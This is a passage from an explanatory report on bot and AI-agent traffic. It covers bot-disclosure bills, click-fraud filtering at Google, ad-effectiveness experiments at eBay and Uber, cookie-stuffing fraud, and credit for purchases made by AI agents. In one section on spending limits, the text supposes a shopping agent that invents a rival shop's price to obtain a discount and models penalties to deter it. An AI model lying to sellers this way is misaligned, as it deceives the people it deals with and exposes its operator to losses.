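Testing ad filters is a closer case under New York's bill. Adalytics' report drew on URLScan.io's disguised crawler. If an advertiser left a newspaper after a similar report, the newspaper could claim that an undeclared crawler had caused it economic harm. The attorney general might decline to act, but the bill has no exemption for research or security. An exemption, or a confidential register of test crawlers held by an auditor, would address this without letting commercial scrapers stay anonymous.

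EFF also objects to the subpoenas in New York's bill, which would let a publisher ask a court clerk to order an internet provider to identify an "alleged violator" before any lawsuit. The bill sets no standard of evidence for the request. Martinez and colleagues add that nothing restricts how the publisher may use the name it receives.

The provider may also name the wrong person. If a hidden bot used a household connection rented out by a cheap television box, the provider would identify the owner of the box. The bill should at least require a publisher to show evidence of harmful crawling first, and let the person challenge the subpoena before the provider hands over a name.

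EFF is right that a name does not reduce the load on a server. A name can help a site decide which visitors to slow down or refuse, but only among visitors that give their names honestly.

Signatures create a different privacy problem, because someone who runs a personal agent with a personal key would be recognisable on every site it visited. If millions of people use one company's agent and all their requests carry the same key, a shop can identify the company but not the individual. Existing anonymous tokens could help people with personal agents. A trusted issuer confirms that a visitor meets some condition, such as having a real account, and the visitor presents a token that the site cannot link to a particular person. The site then learns less about whom to hold responsible if the agent lies, so tokens suit reading pages better than signing contracts.

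### Refusal, higher prices and the power to choose

The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on Perplexity's agent, writing that the ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). Amazon has its own shopping assistant, so a right to exclude other companies' agents would also let it exclude competitors. A shop with few rivals could use a real safety concern to keep customers from comparing prices elsewhere.

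Web Bot Auth does not remove that risk, because sites and their intermediaries still choose which keys to trust. Anyone can publish a key, but a shop may admit only a few well-known operators and turn away a new company's agent even though its signature is valid. If two or three intermediaries maintain these lists for most websites, a small developer they overlook could lose access to much of the web. The intermediaries could reduce this danger by publishing their criteria, explaining refusals and allowing appeals.

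The risk of losing human visitors may deter some sites from refusing bots. Researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks, according to PPC Land. The loss appeared in data on human browsing, so it was not just the missing bots. About 17% of Cloudflare's sites block AI training in some way, but fewer than 1% block search bots entirely, so its customers seem to treat the two differently. A dominant shop risks less by refusing agents, since most of its customers will come back without them.

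A shop might also admit an agent but charge it more. Neither bill restricts what a site may do with the information agents disclose. An agent that says it works for a wealthy travel service, or that it needs a saucepan by tomorrow, reveals information that a human shopper would keep private. A disclosure rule should therefore require an agent to disclose who runs it and what kind of task it has, but not the user's budget or urgency.

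To detect this kind of discrimination, a tester could send one agent that identifies itself and an otherwise identical one that looks like an ordinary customer, then compare the prices. But under the federal bill, deliberately disguising the second agent as a human could be illegal even if the shop suffered no harm. A person could instead look up the ordinary prices by hand, but that would be slow for thousands of products whose prices change every hour.

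## Withholding payment and measuring results

A company can know who runs an agent and still pay for a worthless click, so advertising platforms control payments as well as traffic. They do not bill for clicks they distrust, they hold a publisher's earnings while they investigate, and they credit advertisers for mistakes they find later. Some advertisers also test whether their ads produced any sales.

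### Lane's Gifts and a "reasonable" filter

Lane's Gifts, a shop in Arkansas, led a class action that accused Google of charging advertisers for invalid clicks. Google agreed in 2006 to settle for $90 million, according to ClickZ's *Google's Click-Fraud Efforts Deemed ‘Reasonable’*. Advertisers received their share as credits for Google ads, not cash. Under the settlement, Alexander Tuzhilin, a professor of information systems at New York University, examined Google's defences against invalid clicks as an independent expert.

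Tuzhilin visited Google's campus three times, read internal documents, watched demonstrations and interviewed more than a dozen members of the team that looked for invalid clicks. His report, *The Lane's Gifts v. Google Report*, concluded that Google's efforts were "reasonable". It reached the court on 21 July 2006, according to NYU Stern.

The evidence for that verdict was thin. Google could not give him an error rate because it had no sample of clicks known to be valid or invalid. Tuzhilin thought the company could have built one, though with difficulty. He relied instead on indirect signs, such as the finding that only 2–3% of the clicks caught by a new filter had escaped the older ones. That is reassuring if the new filter looked for a different kind of fraud, but filters built on similar ideas will catch and miss the same clicks.

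Complaints from advertisers had also risen sharply since late 2004, while refunds had barely changed. Tuzhilin considered whether Google had become less generous with refunds, but rejected the idea mainly because its investigators had impressed him. He admitted that, as a scientist, he was used to much more conclusive evidence.

In *Google Click Fraud Report*, the law professor Eric Goldman (2006) was unimpressed by Tuzhilin's report. He pointed out that both sides needed a favourable report because they wanted the judge to approve the settlement. That is a good reason to discount the verdict, but Tuzhilin's report also contains details unflattering to Google. The company launched pay-per-click ads in 2002 with only three filters and added no more for about 18 months. Until March 2005, it also charged for the second click of an accidental double-click. Dropping that charge reduced its revenue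 by a "noticeable" amount, and Tuzhilin could not see why the change had taken so long.

Tuzhilin's explanation of why invalid clicks are hard to define has held up better than his verdict. Google's definitions depended on the intent of the person clicking. Someone might click an ad for a saucepan, look at another shop and click the same ad again ten seconds later to compare prices. If the second click comes a quarter of a second after the first, it is probably a double-click made out of habit. Google has to choose a cut-off between the two, but it can't tell from the timing what the person was thinking. Tuzhilin concluded that nobody could measure the true rate of invalid clicks.

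A platform can avoid this problem by using its own rules to decide which clicks are invalid. But if it publishes the rules, fraudsters can work around them, and if it keeps them secret, advertisers cannot tell what they are paying for. Tuzhilin called this the "Fundamental Problem" of charging by the click. He thought advertisers could partly solve it by trusting the platform or hiring independent auditors.

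He also argued that Google had a strong reason to be honest, because it earned little from invalid clicks compared with what it would lose if advertisers stopped trusting it. But if Google were dishonest, advertisers who cannot check individual clicks might never find out.

### What an advertiser can see now

Google removes most invalid traffic before it bills advertisers. If it finds more afterwards, it issues a credit "where appropriate and possible", according to Google's *About invalid traffic*. The credit adjusts a later invoice and is not a refund.

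Suppose the cookware company's ads receive 10,000 clicks in October at $1 each. Google filters out 800 before billing and charges $9,200. In November it identifies another 150 invalid clicks and credits the company $150. The ordinary campaign report for October still shows 9,200 clicks, because Google freezes those figures at the end of the month. If 90 of the visitors bought a pan, the advertising cost per sale is about $102 in the report, but about $101 after the credit.

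Google's Invalid Activity Credit Report corrects for this by listing the clicks and money credited to each campaign, along with adjusted costs and sales rates (*About the Invalid Activity Credit Report*). It covers only search ads and Performance Max, a type of campaign in which Google's software places ads across its services. The help page appeared by 1 June 2026, but PPC Land could not establish whether the report itself was new (*Google Ads documents invalid activity credit report for the first time*).

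On 12 November 2026, Google added a summary called the Invalid Traffic Overview Card to Google Ads. Sharma (2026) wrote in *We’re introducing a new transparency tool for invalid traffic in Google Ads* that it shows advertisers the credits they have received and the amount Google's filters have saved them. Osmundson (2026) noted in *Google Ads Rolls Out New Invalid Traffic Overview Card* that the savings are an estimate. A large figure could mean that the filters had improved or that more bots had attacked the campaign. The card cannot include fraud that Google missed.

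An advertiser that suspects a problem can ask Google to investigate the previous 60 days. The advertiser can send server logs, IP addresses and the identifier that Google attaches to each click. To protect its filters, Google will not confirm whether it had marked a specific click as valid, but it will report any resulting credit.

If the cookware company submits 100 suspicious clicks and receives $30, it does not learn which clicks Google accepted as invalid. The rest may have been genuine, or Google may have missed them or removed them before billing. Whether advertisers paid for the bots in Adalytics' report remains unresolved partly because outsiders cannot see records of which traffic was judged invalid. Google discloses the details of its filters only to auditors, according to its *Industry standards for measuring clicks*.

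Marketers seem divided about whether to accept this. PPC Land reported on a Lunio survey of 131 senior marketers, in which 38.9% rated their trust in platforms' credits at 4 or lower out of 10. A similar share, 39.7%, gave confidence in the platforms as their reason for not buying separate protection, which Lunio sells.

Credits also repair only part of the damage. Google's filters act after the ad has run, so a bot can still reach the advertiser's website and fill in a form with a false name, even if the advertiser isn't charged for the click. An employee may then spend an hour trying to reach a customer who does not exist. Bidding software may also have learned from the false clicks and shifted spending towards the site that produced them.

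### When fraud stops paying

The Google team that Tuzhilin studied did not expect to catch every invalid click. It wanted to make fraud cost more than it earned, so that fraudsters would move to easier targets. A simple formula shows what that requires:

**Expected profit per fake event = (1 − *d*)*r* − *c***

A fraudster breaks even when *d* = 1 − *c*/*r*, where *r* is the payment for an event that passes every check, *c* is the cost of producing a fake event, and *d* is the share of fake events the fraudster isn't paid for.

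The table uses the 70 cents that the cooking site earned from a $1 click. The costs are invented.

| Share refused payment | Profit if a fake click costs 5 cents | Profit if a fake click costs 35 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65 cents | 35 cents |
| 50% | 30 cents | 0 |
| 80% | 9 cents | −21 cents |
| 95% | −1.5 cents | −31.5 cents |

When fake clicks are cheap to produce, the platform has to refuse about 93% of them to make the fraud unprofitable. If each fake costs 35 cents, refusing half is enough. A check that forces fraudsters to rent home internet connections can therefore be useful even if many of them pass it. It is much less useful against fraudsters who control infected computers, because the owners of those computers pay for the electricity and the connection. If a fake click costs a tenth of a cent, the platform would have to refuse more than 99.8%.

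Holding payment raises *d* by giving the platform more time to find fakes. Suppose the first filter rejects 60% of the 5-cent clicks, leaving the fraudster an average profit of 23 cents per click. The network then holds the publisher's earnings for 60 days. If it finds half of the remaining fakes in that time, *d* rises to 80% and the average profit falls to 9 cents.

The network can do better by cancelling everything it owes to a publisher it catches. Tuzhilin reported that when Google closed a publisher's account, it credited advertisers for all of that publisher's clicks over a certain period, including the valid ones. If a network did this and had an 85% chance of catching the fraudster before payday, *d* would reach 94% and the fraudster would lose money on each click. The fraudster would also have to finance the operation in the meantime, and at 10,000 fake clicks a day, 60 days of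 costs come to $30,000.

Crediting an advertiser doesn't reduce the fraudster's profit if the fraudster has already been paid. Suppose an ad network pays a fraudulent publisher after 30 days and discovers the fraud after 45. The network refunds the advertiser and takes the loss, but the publisher keeps its profit unless the network can recover the payment. An advertiser's credit report is therefore poor evidence of whether fraud has become less profitable.

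The formula leaves out fixed costs, such as writing the software, and the risk of prison. It also leaves out what this protection costs honest publishers. If the cooking site earns $5,800 a month, a 60-day hold keeps about $11,600 from it at any time, and the site could lose all of that to one mistaken accusation.

*Invalid traffic can wipe out unpaid Google ad revenue, MonetizeMore warns* (Rijo, 2026) reports a warning from a company that sells publishers a tool for detecting invalid traffic. Google may also limit the number of ads a publisher can show while it investigates, typically for about 30 days, according to PPC Land. Publishers receive no credits.

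### Switching the ads off

Filters and payment holds judge individual clicks. An advertiser can avoid that problem by stopping some of its ads and counting sales.

eBay did this in 2012. The economists Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis described the experiments in a paper published in 2015. eBay first stopped paying for ads shown to people who searched for its own name on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine, while it continued to buy them on Google. It kept 99.5% of the traffic, because people who could no longer click the ad clicked the ordinary search result just below it.

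The second experiment covered searches that did not mention eBay, such as those for a type of product. eBay switched off its Google ads in a randomly chosen group of US regions for about two months and compared sales there with sales elsewhere. The difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The economists estimated a return of −63%, or a loss of 63 cents for every dollar spent. An earlier estimate based only on how sales and ad spending rose and fell together was more than 1,600%.

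Most of the ad money went on clicks from regular customers who would have bought something anyway. No fraud was involved, so every click could have passed an invalid-traffic check and still been worth almost nothing to eBay. The ads did increase purchases by people who were new to eBay or rarely used it, so a cookware company that few people have heard of might get a much better return.

Uber's experience was less carefully controlled but involved something closer to fraud. In 2017 activists complained that Uber's ads were appearing on Breitbart, a political website Uber had tried to exclude. Kevin Frisch, who ran this kind of advertising at Uber, later said in a podcast interview that the company investigated and eventually switched off about $100 million of its $150 million in annual spending. The number of riders installing the app barely changed.

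Frisch said that many installs previously credited to ads now appeared as "organic", meaning credited to no ad. A steady total suggests that the users were real and that the ad networks had taken credit for people who would have installed the app anyway. If the networks had been inventing the installs, the total should have fallen when Uber stopped paying. But Uber had no comparison group, and other causes of growth could have hidden a small loss.

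### False claims of credit

Paying only for sales or installs may protect advertisers against fake audiences, since bots will not buy the advertised product. Google was testing that kind of pricing in 2006, and Tuzhilin reported that some analysts thought it less open to fraud. He was more cautious, because a fraudster could put goods in a shopping basket without intending to buy them.

Someone can also claim credit for a real purchase. Many shops pay commission to affiliates, which are websites that send them customers. When a visitor clicks an affiliate's link, the shop stores a small file called a cookie in the visitor's browser. If the visitor buys something within a set period, often 30 days, the shop reads the cookie and pays the affiliate.

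In cookie stuffing, a dishonest affiliate's page automatically requests the affiliate link, for example by disguising it as an invisible image. The visitor's browser receives the cookie even though the visitor never sees or clicks the link. Suppose 100,000 people visit the page and 500 of them happen to buy from the shop in the next month. At $3 per sale, the affiliate collects $1,500 for sales it did nothing to bring about. The trick works best against large shops, because more of the visitors were going to buy there anyway.

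eBay was a victim of this too. It paid about $28 million in commissions over several years to a company run by Shawn Hogan, one of its most successful affiliates, then sued him in 2008 for cookie stuffing. Hogan pleaded guilty to wire fraud and received a five-month prison sentence.

An affiliate who falsely claims credit for a sale may get past a bot filter, because the customer and the purchase are both real. The Media Rating Council still counts cookie stuffing and falsified credit for sales as sophisticated invalid traffic, according to PPC Land.

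App advertising has a similar problem. The tools that measure it, one of which SlopAds' operators used to hide from inspectors, often credit the last ad a person clicked before installing an app. An ad network can report clicks from millions of phones whose owners never touched an ad, then wait for some of those people to install the app. The profit formula explains the appeal, since each false click costs almost nothing and the shop or app maker sees a real customer and has little reason to refuse payment.

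An experiment like eBay's can expose the problem, because sales hold steady when the company stops paying. According to the IAB (2025), the Media Rating Council's rules for measuring results require proof that an ad caused the customer's action. A record that the click came before the purchase does not prove that.

### Limits on agents that spend money

Payment controls suit AI agents because they can work without anyone knowing how the agent reached its decision. But Tuzhilin accepted Google's practice of fixing its filters after an attack only because the company could credit its customers. He wrote that this approach would be unacceptable for threats such as viruses and terrorism, where the damage is irreversible. An agent's purchases fall between these cases in how easily they can be reversed.

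Under delayed settlement, a payment company holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive. If an agent buys a $30 saucepan from a fake shop, the shop earns nothing. But an honest shop has to wait for its money, and a dishonest customer can claim that the parcel never came. The payment company therefore needs delivery records from someone other than the buyer or the seller.

A delay also has to produce new information to be useful. A missing parcel becomes obvious after two weeks, but waiting doesn't reveal that an offer from a rival shop was invented. A shop that holds back a discount gains nothing unless it uses the time to check the offer.

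A spending limit reduces the size of a loss without making the agent any harder to mislead. With a limit of $50 a day, an agent that keeps buying from a fake shop can still lose $1,500 in a month if nobody checks. Agents built on the same model may all accept the same false offer, so a company with 200 agents, each with that limit, could lose $10,000 in a day. It needs a limit for the whole group as well.

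If an agent orders the wrong pan, the user can return it, although someone still has to pay for shipping. A custom-made kitchen or a signed lease is much harder to undo. A user could let an agent make refundable purchases alone and approve the rest personally. Price is an imperfect guide to whether a purchase can be reversed, because a $40 non-refundable ticket may be harder to undo than a $400 appliance.

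Withholding a discount does little to deter an agent that invents a rival's price. The lie may save $10 and costs almost nothing, so even if the shop catches one lie in ten, each attempt is worth about $9 on average. A penalty *P* for each detected lie changes the formula:

**Expected gain per lie = (1 − *d*)*r* − *dP* − *c***

When *d* is 10%, the penalty has to be about $90 to make lying unprofitable. No customer would leave a $90 deposit to buy a $30 saucepan, but the company that operates the agent could post a single deposit to cover all its customers' purchases. If the shop wrongly accused 1% of honest agents, the penalties would add an average of 90 cents to each honest purchase, so operators would need a way to appeal.

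The penalty works only if someone responds to it. An agent that has no information about the deposit will not change its behaviour, but the operator will have a reason to test the agent before release and to investigate complaints afterwards.

### Who earns the credit when an agent buys

An agent may read a recipe site's review of saucepans, compare prices through a shopping service and order from the cookware company. The site, the service and the agent's operator could all claim credit for the sale.

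The IAB's AI-Era Attribution Blueprint, published on 12 November 2026, divides sales into three classes, Human-Owned, AI-Assisted and AI-Executed, according to how far AI took over from the customer in forming the idea, choosing the product and paying for it. It sets out who may claim a role in each kind of sale and what evidence they need, but it does not assign percentages of credit, Rijo reported.

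The working group included Walmart, Microsoft, WPP Media and the publisher People Inc., according to *IAB blueprint highlights gaps in measuring AI’s sales impact* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). When Digiday asked what the members found hardest to agree on, the IAB's Caroline Giegerich said "everything". She described the finished document as more of a call to action.

AI platforms hold much of the evidence needed to assign credit for a sale. Under the blueprint, a site whose review contributed to an AI answer could claim some credit for the sale, but a visible citation does not show how much the review influenced the answer. The IAB wants platforms to disclose their sources, label the traffic they send and identify paid recommendations.

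Even then, the platforms would supply the data used to judge their own contribution. Michael Bishop of the ad platform OpenAds told Digiday that Facebook wrote the code that measured its ads, and that outside measurement firms tested the code without seeing inside the system.

Advertisers rely on weaker signs. In an IAB study, 44% of ad buyers used direct visits and searches for a brand's name as proxies for AI influence they could not track. Data from the analytics firm Similarweb offer some support for this approach, since people who received a brand recommendation from an AI assistant were 2.5 times as likely to visit the brand's site within a week. Search received credit for 55.9% of those visits. But people who ask an assistant about saucepans may already be planning to buy one, and eBay's first experiment showed that many people search for a brand after they have decided to visit its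 site.

The blueprint suggests that advertisers might ask a chatbot what data would validate a platform's claim that AI drove 20% of sales. One good way to get such data is an experiment. Suppose the cookware company pays an agent service $3 for each sale. It could leave the commission offer out of a random half of its replies to the service's agents. If 10,000 requests with the offer lead to 300 sales and 10,000 without it lead to 280, the company has paid $900 in commission for 20 extra sales, or $45 for each extra sale of a $30 pan.

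Those 20 sales could also be due to chance. With groups of this size, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 26 sales to a gain of 66. Ten times as many requests would narrow the margin of error to about 15 sales per 10,000 in either direction. A large retailer could manage that many requests, but a small one probably could not.

The method also works only for something the company can switch off. It can withdraw a commission, but it cannot remove a favourable review's influence on an AI platform's model, so a publisher that wants to prove the value of its reviews would need the platform to run the experiment.
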